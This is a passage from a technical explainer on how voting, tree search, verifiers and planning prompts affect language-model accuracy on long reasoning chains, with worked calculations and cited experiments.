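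2. Sample many responses, choosing each token partly at random so that the chains differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and return the most common answer.

Self-consistency relies on correct chains of reasoning agreeing on a final answer more often than wrong ones do. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's 2022 model PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

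Wang and colleagues also tested models on questions with more steps than the examples in the prompt. In one task, the examples tracked a coin through two flips, and the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four. Voting raised PaLM-540B's score from 88.2% to 91.2%. The much smaller UL2-20B scored 50.4% with one chain and 50.5% with a vote over 40. Voting didn't help because the model was performing at chance, and taking the majority of random guesses doesn't improve accuracy.

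### When voting helps and when it hurts

Voting helps on a question if the right answer is the most common one among the model's responses. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. On a true-or-false question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two possible answers, the vote converges on the right one as responses are added only if a single response to that question is right more than half the time. A high average accuracy over the whole test does not guarantee this for a particular question.

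Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 0.95, and a test has equal numbers of provable and unprovable questions that each take 20 steps. An intact chain (one with no errors) always gives the right answer, and the probability that a chain is intact is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. The effect of voting depends on which answers the other 64% of chains give.

If broken chains guess at random, half of them are right, so a single chain is right 68% of the time. This holds for every question, provable or not, so a majority vote among 15 independent chains gives the right answer about 93% of the time.

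If broken chains always answer "unprovable", a single chain is still right on every unprovable question and on 36% of the provable ones, which averages to 68%. But on a provable question, 64% of the votes are wrong on average, so a majority vote of 15 chains is right only 13% of the time. Voting therefore lowers overall accuracy to about 56%, and more votes would push it closer to 50%.

| Steps | Intact chains | Accuracy of one chain | 15 votes, broken chains guess | 15 votes, broken chains say "unprovable" |
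|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 89% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | 99.6% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 68% | 93% | 56% |
| 40 | 13% | 56% | 69% | 50% |

In the last column, voting raises accuracy at 10 steps and lowers it at 20. The effect reverses at the model's 50% horizon (13.5 steps) because most chains for a provable question are broken beyond that point. Voting therefore makes accuracy drop more abruptly with depth. The last column is also closer to what Al-Negheimish and colleagues observed on ProLong, where several models increasingly answered "unprovable" beyond depth 10.

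Even when voting works well, it improves answers more than proofs. In the 20-step example with random guessing, voting raises answer accuracy from 68% to 93%. But only 53% of the chains with the right answer are intact. If the system shows the user one of the chains that gave the winning answer, the user sees an intact proof about 49% of the time, compared with 36% for a single chain.

### How often wrong answers agree

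The calculation for random guessing assumes that the chains fail independently. Chains from the same model share its training and its blind spots, so their errors can coincide. *Odds Law* (2026) shows how much this can reduce the value of extra votes. If the correlation between any two votes is *γ*, then *n* votes are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*]

independent ones, judged by how much the vote share varies. At a correlation of 0.1, 15 votes are worth about 6, and a thousand are worth about 10.

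Correlation between votes by itself only slows the improvement from adding more votes. But if a shared cause can make each vote more likely wrong than right, adding votes cannot eliminate the error. *Odds Law* proves that, as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that such a cause is present.

Majority voting often lowers accuracy on individual questions when a test is hard for the model. If 30% of a model's samples choose the right option and 50% choose the same wrong one, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for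 Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B.

Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 points. Strong agreement among samples did not reliably indicate a right answer. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama.

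Neither of those is a reasoning model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how reasoning affects agreement between samples, using two Qwen3 models whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The study used five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, with eight samples per question.

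Thinking made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. The increase persisted when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

When a model's wrong answers match, voting helps less on the questions the model finds hard, but thinking also left fewer hard questions. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without thinking. Since these models think by writing a longer chain, the result suggests that better chains alone do not make voting more effective at removing the remaining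 errors.

### Giving some votes more weight

A weighted vote can in principle select a right answer that only a minority of chains reach. One obvious method is to give more weight to chains in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighting rarely changed the answer, and when it did, the new answer was right only 56% of the time.

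Iwase and colleagues found a more useful signal by cutting off each chain three-quarters of the way through, having the model write a new ending, and checking whether the answer stayed the same. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on one set of competition mathematics problems, the rates were 88% for right answers and 48% for wrong ones.

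If right answers reappear 80% of the time and wrong ones 40%, giving extra weight to answers that reappear lowers the share of right chains needed to win the vote on a two-answer question from one half to one third. In the 20-step example, 36% of chains are right on provable questions, so the right answer would narrowly win. But the tests covered only mathematics and science, and when a model fails to complete a long proof, "unprovable" might reappear just as reliably as a right answer does.

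A method that overrides the majority vote can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts these two outcomes separately. A correction is possible only if at least one sampled chain reached the right answer.

### Whether voting improves the reasoning

Saparov and He tested a form of voting on whole proofs. They took 40 samples from InstructGPT for each of 100 five-hop problems and translated each chain of thought into a sequence of logical statements. They scored each chain based on the average probability the model assigned to its tokens. They then added up the scores of chains with the same sequence and selected the proof with the highest total.

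This method got 56% of proofs right, compared with 54.5% for a single chain, which is not a significant difference. It is stricter than ordinary self-consistency because it splits the vote between two sound proofs if one of them skips a hop.

In one of the problems, Polly is an impus and the question is whether Polly is angry. The correct proof reaches "Polly is a yumpus" and applies the rule that yumpuses are angry. Saparov and He show three chains, two of which continue to "Polly is a vumpus" instead and end with the wrong answer. The model gave one of these two an average probability of about 98% per token, compared with 95% for the correct proof. In the problems they inspected where the vote failed, the model consistently gave wrong proofs a higher probability than correct ones.

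*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether voting improves the reasoning or only the answer, using four models and 100 GSM8K problems. Mehta also had each model answer without a chain of thought, and counted a chain as "faithful" if its answer differed from this direct answer, assuming that the written steps must then have affected the result. With five votes, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its share of faithful chains hardly changed, from 54% to 51%.

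This is expected, because voting does not change how the model writes each chain, so the chains' average quality cannot depend on how many there are. For Claude Opus 4.5, however, the reported share of faithful chains rose from 27% with one sample to 89% with five, then fell to 66% with 20, probably because of a measurement problem. The model's reported accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some trials are missing. The test shows only whether the written steps changed the answer, not whether they were valid.

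Self-consistency therefore leaves step accuracy where it was, and intact chains still become rarer as the proof gets longer.

### Voting at each step

Voting after every step can stop a mistake before later steps build on it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into single steps and called the model separately for each vote. At every step, their system collects proposals until one has *k* more votes than any other, then carries out that proposal and moves on.

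To find how reliable this is, suppose each vote is right with probability *p*. Assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes support the same wrong step. Whenever the right step wins, it has received exactly *k* more votes than the wrong one. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong step wins instead. The original sequence is more likely than the reversed one by a factor of [*p*/(1 − *p*)]<sup>*k*</sup>, however many votes there were in total. The odds in favor of the right step are therefore *p*<sup>*k*</sup> to (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and

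*P*(right step wins) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup> / [*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

This takes the place of step accuracy in the geometric law. The table shows what happens when *p* is 0.95.

| Lead required (*k*) | Error rate per step | 20 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 5% | 36% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 95% | 6% | about 0% |
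| 3 | 0.015% | 99.7% | 86% | about 0% |
| 4 | 0.0008% | 99.98% | 99% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.00004% | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.000002% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 98% |

Each extra vote of lead makes errors about 19 times rarer, since *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19. The task can then be about 19 times longer with the same chance of success. For a task of *N* steps and a target success rate *t*, the lead required is approximately

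*k* ≈ [ln *N* − ln(−ln *t*)] / ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)],

rounded up. The lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% chance of success, a lead of 2 is enough for 20 steps and a lead of 6 is enough for a million.

Voting at each step also takes only modest compute. A step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, or 3.3 when *k* is 3. A 20-step proof then takes about 67 single-step responses and succeeds 99.7% of the time. With self-consistency over 15 chains, the model writes 300 steps and reaches 93% only if broken chains end in random answers.

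Voting on longer blocks loses much of this advantage, because two samples are less likely to match over many steps. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, using blocks of *m* steps multiplies the computation by roughly 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. When *p* is 0.95, that factor is about 2.6 for 20-step blocks and 160 for 100-step blocks.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

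Each call to the model included the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returned a move and the resulting positions. Each call left out the rest of the history, so the text of earlier mistakes could not affect the model.

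The researchers first measured error rates on a sample of steps. The rates did not rise noticeably with more disks, so it was reasonable to assume a constant *p*. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model without reasoning training, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. A lead of 3 was enough for a projected 95% chance of success, which by the formula requires an error rate below about 0.36%.

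The system also discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long responses were often a sign of confused reasoning. About 10% of those over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

The run finished with every move correct. Most steps needed only three votes, but one needed 18 before the right move led by three. In some responses to that step, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2.

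That step shows that errors were not fully independent. In an earlier test, 10,000 steps were each run twice, and no step went wrong both times. Over the full million steps, when the system accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed many of these double errors.

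### What step-by-step voting needs

The success of this run depended on three features of the puzzle that a deep proof may not have.

**The steps are known in advance.** The prompt contained the full strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. When the model has to choose its own route, as in the goggles problem, the step with the most votes may be valid but useless. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having the model divide up a task itself. In a preliminary test, the system multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time.

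The state is short and easy to check. The positions of 20 disks fit on one line, and a program can compare two votes exactly and reject a response that omits a disk. For a proof whose rules have several conditions, the model needs a growing list of earlier conclusions, and it may still have to search thousands of rules at every step. If the votes are sentences, the program must also recognize different wordings of the same step.

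**Errors rarely coincide.** Under the formula, voting favors the right answer at a step only if *p* is above 0.5 at that step. If the model is right 40% of the time at one step and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of 3 votes lowers the chance of success there to 23%, and a lead of 6 lowers it to 8%. One such step can make the whole task fail, even if average step accuracy is high.

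In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found the same problem in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two blocks of *n* pieces on a single row, which takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. They again supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each step. With *n* = 11, or 143 moves, the reasoning model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with voting that required a lead of 3 votes. With *n* = 12, or 168 moves, it solved the puzzle in only 16% of runs with voting.

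The extra 25 moves do not explain such a large drop. Most steps had almost no errors, but from *n* = 12 onwards o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% at any step. The hard steps differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help.

Their own remedy gives the model more context when its votes disagree. The model predicts the next eight steps from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on the predictions for the current step. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few steps later, which can help the model detect the error. This method raised o4-mini's success rate at *n* = 12 from 16% to 56%. The success rate was higher still at *n* = 13, at 76%, so the hardest steps do not simply become more common as the puzzle grows.

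## Tree-of-thought search

Voting at each step can still select a valid but useless step. In tree-of-thought search, the model instead scores several proposed steps by how promising they are, while a separate program tracks the branches so that the search can return to one it left earlier. InstructGPT had to track the branches itself when Saparov and He gave it examples of backtracking, and the examples barely helped.

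### Searching for the goggles proof

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a breadth-first and a depth-first version. Breadth-first search extends all its branches together. After "Rosa is a trainee", the model might propose "Rosa is a staff member", "Rosa has a mentor" and "Rosa is a visitor". A second prompt has the model rate each proposal, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps only the *b* highest-rated proposals.

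With *b* = 2, a good scorer drops the visitor branch, which doesn't follow from the rules. The next round extends the other two branches to "has a badge" and "files a weekly report". In the third round, the badge leads to the laboratory, while no rule applies to the report. The fourth round reaches the goggles. With *b* = 1, the search fails if the model rates the mentor above the staff member, because it drops the only branch that leads to the goal.

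Depth-first search follows the best-rated step first and backtracks when it runs out of steps or when a rating falls below a set threshold. If the model rates the mentor step higher, the search continues to the weekly report, finds no applicable rule, returns to the start and tries "staff member". The early mistake adds only a few calls to the model. But if the rating for "staff member" is below the threshold, the search never tries that branch and misses the proof.

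The number of calls depends mainly on how many branches the program keeps after each step. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, one call proposes three next steps, and scoring each proposal takes another call. Keeping one branch takes 80 calls, 20 to propose steps and 60 to score them. Keeping five branches takes 376 calls. Keeping every branch would produce 3<sup>20</sup> branches, or about 3.5 billion, by the last step.

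Depth-first search also needs 80 calls if it never takes a wrong branch. If it takes one that splits three ways at each of the next five levels, it may have to examine 363 more states before it leaves that branch.

### How the scorer sets the decay rate

Suppose again that step accuracy is 0.95, the model makes three proposals per step, and the program keeps one branch. If the proposals fail independently, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or 99.99%. Let *q* be the probability that the scorer picks a right step when there is one on the list. The chance of completing *N* steps is then

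*P*(correct) = [(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>) × *q*]<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Method | 20 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, no search | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| Search, scorer right 90% of the time | 12% | 6.6 steps |
| Search, scorer right 95% of the time | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| Search, scorer right 99% of the time | 82% | 68 steps |
| Search, scorer right 99.9% of the time | 98% | 616 steps |

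The list of candidate steps almost always includes a right one, so the scorer's accuracy largely replaces step accuracy in the geometric law. Without search, the model writes a right step 95% of the time, so search helps only if the scorer picks one more often than that.

The formula assumes that *q* is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the search cannot recover from a wrong choice. The 90% row also applies only if the proposals differ from one another, so that the list contains wrong options even when the model's first proposal is right. If the program instead draws three independent samples, all three are right 86% of the time, and the scorer cannot choose wrongly in those cases. With independent samples, picking at random would be as accurate as following a single chain. A scorer that chooses correctly in 90% of the cases with both right and wrong samples would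 raise 20-step success to 75%.

Generating more proposals per step can make the search less accurate. If each wrong proposal has an independent 1% chance of outscoring the right one, a search with two wrong proposals per step chooses correctly at all 20 steps 67% of the time, compared with 16% for a search with nine.

Keeping more branches makes the search less likely to discard the right step, which only has to rank among the top *b*. If the scorer ranks the right step first 90% of the time but in the top two 98% of the time, keeping two branches raises 20-step success from 12% to 67%. Success still falls exponentially with depth, and the 98% may be optimistic because, from the second step onwards, the right proposal competes with five others. If the scorer rates the mentor branch highly, continuations of that branch can fill both places.

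### The Game of 24

Yao and colleagues' best-known result comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought and 9% with a vote over 100 chains. Breadth-first search solved 45% when it kept one branch and 74% when it kept five. Picking a correct chain whenever the 100 chains included one would have solved only 49%.

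The search explored about 70 states per puzzle, with four model calls for each state, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains of thought.

The game suits the method because partial solutions are easy to judge. A solution has only three steps, and the scorer can judge each one from the remaining numbers alone. For example, 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it. A bad first step also makes 24 unreachable, and about 60% of the chains had already failed after their first step.

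When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 score them, the search solved 64% of the puzzles, compared with 31% when the roles were reversed. Proposing steps was therefore the harder part of this game. In the goggles problem, proposing "staff member" and "has a mentor" is easy, but scoring them is harder. Neither sentence mentions goggles, so the scorer has to work out much of the remaining proof to tell which is useful.

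Scoring was a bigger problem in 5×5 crosswords, for which Yao and colleagues used depth-first search. The search got 60% of words right, compared with 20% without backtracking. But GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct position impossible because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", and the search then abandoned that position. With this pruning turned off, the search found full solutions to three puzzles it had missed, although its word accuracy fell to 41.5%.

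Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs* that search is worthwhile when a short solution is hard to find without trying alternatives. In 49 of the 50 school mathematics problems they examined, a solver could just keep picking an equation with one unknown. On such problems, self-consistency did better than tree search for the same number of tokens.

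By that standard, the goggles problem does not need a tree either. A solver can apply every rule that fits until nothing new follows, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the problem. For proofs of this kind, a good search mainly avoids writing out useless conclusions.

### Monte Carlo tree search on PrOntoQA

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, tested a more elaborate search on deduction. Their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its effort on branches that have scored well so far. Each iteration has four phases:

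1. Selection follows the existing tree from the starting fact to a state that has no continuations yet.
2. Expansion has the model propose several rules to apply there and write the fact that each one gives.
3. Simulation continues from one of these facts to the end of a chain, taking the best-scoring step each time.
4. Back-propagation uses the scores along that chain to update the value of every choice that led to it.

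During selection, the program picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *w*√[ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *Q* is the estimated future score of the action, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of visits to the state the action leads to, and *w* sets how much the program explores. Suppose "staff member" has a *Q* of 0.6 after eight visits and "has a mentor" has a *Q* of 0.5 after two. With *w* = 1, the totals are 1.14 and 1.57, so the next iteration tries "has a mentor" again. If that branch keeps scoring badly, its total falls and the search returns to "staff member".

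Hao and colleagues had LLaMA-33B score its own reasoning steps on PrOntoQA by asking it whether each step was correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. On 500 problems of three to five hops, 20 iterations of search raised proof accuracy from 64.8% with chain-of-thought to 78.8%. Answer accuracy rose from 87.8% to 94.2%, compared with 89.8% for a vote over 20 chains.

If a typical proof has four hops, these proof scores correspond to about 90% accuracy per hop for chain-of-thought and 94% for the search. The search reduced errors, but on the easier version of PrOntoQA, which uses real categories and true rules. Hao and colleagues pooled all three depths, so the PrOntoQA results do not show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with depth.

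They did report results by length for the block-stacking task Blocksworld. The table gives the success rate of Llama-2 70B with ten iterations of search.

| Shortest plan | Examples in the prompt have the same length | Examples have mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100% | 67% |
| 4 steps | 99% | 76% |
| 6 steps | 75% | 74% |
| 8 steps | 61% | 48% |
| 10 steps | 32% | 17% |
| 12 steps | 32% | 9% |

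Chain-of-thought had almost completely failed by six steps, at 6% and 2%. With search, accuracy still fell, but on longer plans. Part of the gain came from outside the model, because a program listed the legal moves and the score included the number of goal conditions each arrangement met. A proof has no such count, so although the goggles proof is half finished after "Rosa has a badge", its goal is still unmet.

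### LogicTree

In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) designed a depth-first search specifically for deduction. The model performs four narrow tasks instead of judging how promising a step looks. It picks every rule that a fact at least partly satisfies, applies one rule, looks for any missing fact the rule needs, and checks whether the new conclusion settles the question.

A shared store holds all the facts derived so far. Suppose laboratory access also required safety training. The branch that reaches "Rosa has a badge" would stall, but if another branch had already derived that Rosa has safety training, the program could fetch that fact and continue. Ordinary tree-of-thought cannot share conclusions between branches. The program also uses the store to detect repeated conclusions, which it treats as dead ends.

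Before applying the rules, the program ranks them by how much their subjects and predicates overlap with the question. With GPT-4o on ProofWriter, this ranking led to 23.5 model calls per problem and 97.0% proof accuracy. When GPT-4o ranked the facts and rules instead, the search needed 30.6 calls, not counting those used for ranking, and accuracy was 94.8%. The advantage of word overlap may depend on templated wording. In Rosa's proof, word overlap would favor the goggles rule at the end, but it could not separate "staff member" from "has a mentor" at the start.

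Across five test sets, He and Roy checked GPT-4o's proofs by hand. Proof accuracy was 95.6% with LogicTree, 83.1% with tree-of-thought and 72.0% with chain-of-thought. On ProofWriter, LogicTree was the most accurate method at every depth, and removing its shared store lowered its accuracy from 97.0% to 90.0%.

These results cover only shallow proofs. ProofWriter stops at depth 5, and He and Roy limited each search to 80 model calls. A typical ProLong problem at depth 10 has 95 rules, all of which belong to the proof, so 80 calls would not be enough to apply each rule once. LogicTree also depends on the model to notice every relevant rule. If the model misses the only rule that leads to the goal, searching every other branch will not find the proof.

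### How well models judge their own work

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of scorer mistake by where the scorer places the first faulty step. If it places the fault too late, the search continues along a broken branch, and if too early, the search abandons a good one. The second mistake becomes more likely as proofs get longer. A scorer that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps would reject at least one step in 64% of sound 20-step proofs.

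Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of mistake on complete answers. GPT-4 answered a problem, checked its own answer, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a program that is always right checked each answer and told GPT-4 only whether it was correct.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
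|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% | 0.5% |

Checking its own work helped GPT-4 only on Blocksworld. On the Game of 24, it judged 87% of answers correctly, but that is too low when few answers are right. If 5% of answers are right, a checker with the same error rates accepts about five wrong answers for every two right ones.

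Yao and colleagues had used the same 100 puzzles and also relied on GPT-4's judgement, but their search solved 74%. Their scorer's task was easier because it judged a few remaining numbers instead of a whole expression, and the search needed only a ranking. A scorer that scores every step too low can still rank the right one first, whereas an overly strict checker that must accept or reject each answer will reject correct ones.

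Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete solutions and returns the one the scorer rates highest. They tested both methods on database queries and school mathematics, using the correct answers to simulate scorers of different accuracy. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was at most 80% accurate, and overtook it only at about 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

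Real scorers mostly fell short of the required accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right database query over a wrong one about 76% of the time, though it reached 94% on the mathematics problems. Running the queries and showing GPT-3.5 the results raised its accuracy in choosing between them to about 90%, but tree search still did not significantly outperform re-ranking. These models are now old, and newer ones may score more accurately. The 90% requirement applies to short programs, and the scorer calculation suggests that it rises with the number of steps.

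### Trained and formal checkers

A separate model trained to score steps can replace self-evaluation, but the result depends on what it is trained to score. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and compared it with an existing checker that estimates whether each step is correct. They used both to guide a small Qwen2.5 mathematics model. One test was a set of 100 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

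A single chain solved 44.2% of these puzzles. Search guided by step correctness solved 38.0%, while search guided by predicted success solved 55.0%. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a model can restate the problem or list its conditions without making progress. A correctness checker will score those steps highly, just as it would give "Rosa has a mentor" the top score.

Wider searches were sometimes less accurate. On science questions and olympiad mathematics, which differed from the checkers' training data, accuracy began to fall once the search kept about three to five branches and generated as many proposals for each. With more candidates, the checker is more likely to give its highest score to a wrong step.

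Fadeeva and colleagues' own method keeps some randomness to avoid this. It accepts a proposed step with a probability based on both scores, builds five chains this way and takes a vote. At its best setting, it solved 64.5% of the logic puzzles, compared with 56.0% for ordinary self-consistency using about the same number of tokens. But a standard search guided by predicted success also reached 64.5% when it voted over its finished branches, so the vote may explain much of the gain.

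A formal checker never accepts an invalid step, which is enough to nearly eliminate the decay in accuracy with depth on an unbranched proof. A model with a step accuracy of 0.95 and up to three independent tries per step would complete 100 steps 98.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single chain. If the checker examines only the finished proof, at least one of 15 complete attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time at 20 steps but only about 9% of the time at 100.

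On a branching problem, the checker would still accept every valid step that leads away from the goal. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested a similar situation with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. A program listed the legal moves, and the model chose one at a time, for up to 50 moves. None of the four models solved any puzzles. One of them, GPT-5-Thinking, had solved 30% when it planned the whole sequence in one response with examples of a search algorithm in its prompt. The models often went in circles or chose legal moves that brought the puzzle no closer to a solution.

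## Planning-based prompting

In planning-based prompting, the model first decides what to prove next and then proves it separately, whereas tree search proposes several steps and then scores them. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model chooses a rule and applies it in the same sentence. When it writes "Rosa is a staff member", for example, it both picks rule 1 over rule 5 and applies it. Researchers developed the main planning methods in 2022 and 2023 and tested them on models of that period, which were far weaker than current ones.

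### What a plan can repair

Step accuracy is the probability that the model chooses a useful step multiplied by the probability that it then carries out that step correctly. A perfect plan raises the probability of choosing a useful step to 100% but doesn't change how reliably the model carries it out, so a plan helps more when choosing steps is the model's weaker skill. Both models in this table have a step accuracy of about 0.95 and never recover from a wrong step.

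| | Right choice | Right execution | 50% horizon | 50% horizon with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at choosing | 96% | 99% | 13.6 steps | 69 steps |
| Weak at execution | 99% | 96% | 13.6 steps | 17 steps |

Planning helps only if the model chooses better when it has a separate prompt for choosing. A model that makes each of 20 choices correctly 96% of the time will get all 20 right 44% of the time, whether it writes them down in advance or chooses as it goes along.

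A plan fixed at the start can also commit the model to the wrong steps. If the plan for Rosa goes through the mentor and the weekly report, the model can carry out both steps correctly and still have no way to reach the conclusion about the goggles, so it has to give up or invent a rule. Methods that choose one step at a time can still switch to different steps.

### Listing the subproblems first

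In plan-and-solve prompting, the model writes a short plan for the whole proof and then a solution that follows it. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced a related method with two stages. In the first, the model sees examples of problems split into parts and splits the new problem the same way. For the goggles proof, the list would be:

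1. Is Rosa a staff member?
2. Does Rosa have a badge?
3. Can Rosa enter the laboratory?
4. Must Rosa wear goggles?

In the second stage, the model answers these questions in order, and each prompt includes the earlier questions and answers. However, the model must find the route from "trainee" to "goggles" before it can write the list, and finding the route is the hard part of a branching proof.

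Zhou and colleagues tested the method on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. In one task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The prompt contained one list of two words and one of three. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 attempted 500 lists at each of several lengths.

| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
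| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

As lists grew from 4 to 12 words, each extra word cut accuracy by about 11% on average with chain-of-thought and by 3% with least-to-most. Giving chain-of-thought eight examples instead of two raised its accuracy on 12-word lists only to 38.4%. Least-to-most therefore lowered the error rate per step.

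Better planning explains little of this gain, because a list of words is easy to split up. The larger change was in execution. The chain-of-thought examples join all the letters in one final step, which gets bigger as the list grows, while the least-to-most examples add one letter at a time to the previous answer. Most of the remaining errors were also in execution. In one case, the model had to add "s" to "wsn" and wrote "wsnss".

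The same pattern appeared on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Least-to-most solved 99.7% of the long commands, while chain-of-thought solved 16.2%. In all 13 least-to-most failures, the model misread how words combine, for instance by treating "after" as "and".

The gain was much smaller on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the right way to split a problem is less obvious. The prompt contained a single two-step example.

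| Steps in the solution | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |

Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the mathematics problems it had failed if they split the problems up by hand, so planning was the main obstacle. They add that splitting a mathematics problem into solvable parts essentially solves it, which means the handmade plans supplied much of the answer. They also found that examples of splitting one kind of problem do not teach the model to split another.

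### Choosing premises, then inferring

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) plans only one step ahead. A selection prompt shows the model the question and all the facts and rules, and the model picks the few it needs next. For Rosa, these might be "Every trainee is a staff member" and "Rosa is a trainee". An inference prompt then shows the model only those two sentences, without the question, and the model writes "Rosa is a staff member". The program adds this sentence to the facts and repeats both steps.

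Separating selection from inference prevents some errors. During selection, the program has the model score every sentence in the problem and takes the most probable one, so the model cannot pick a rule that isn't in the problem. During inference, the model cannot jump to the answer, because it is not given the question. But the model can still select "Every trainee has a mentor".

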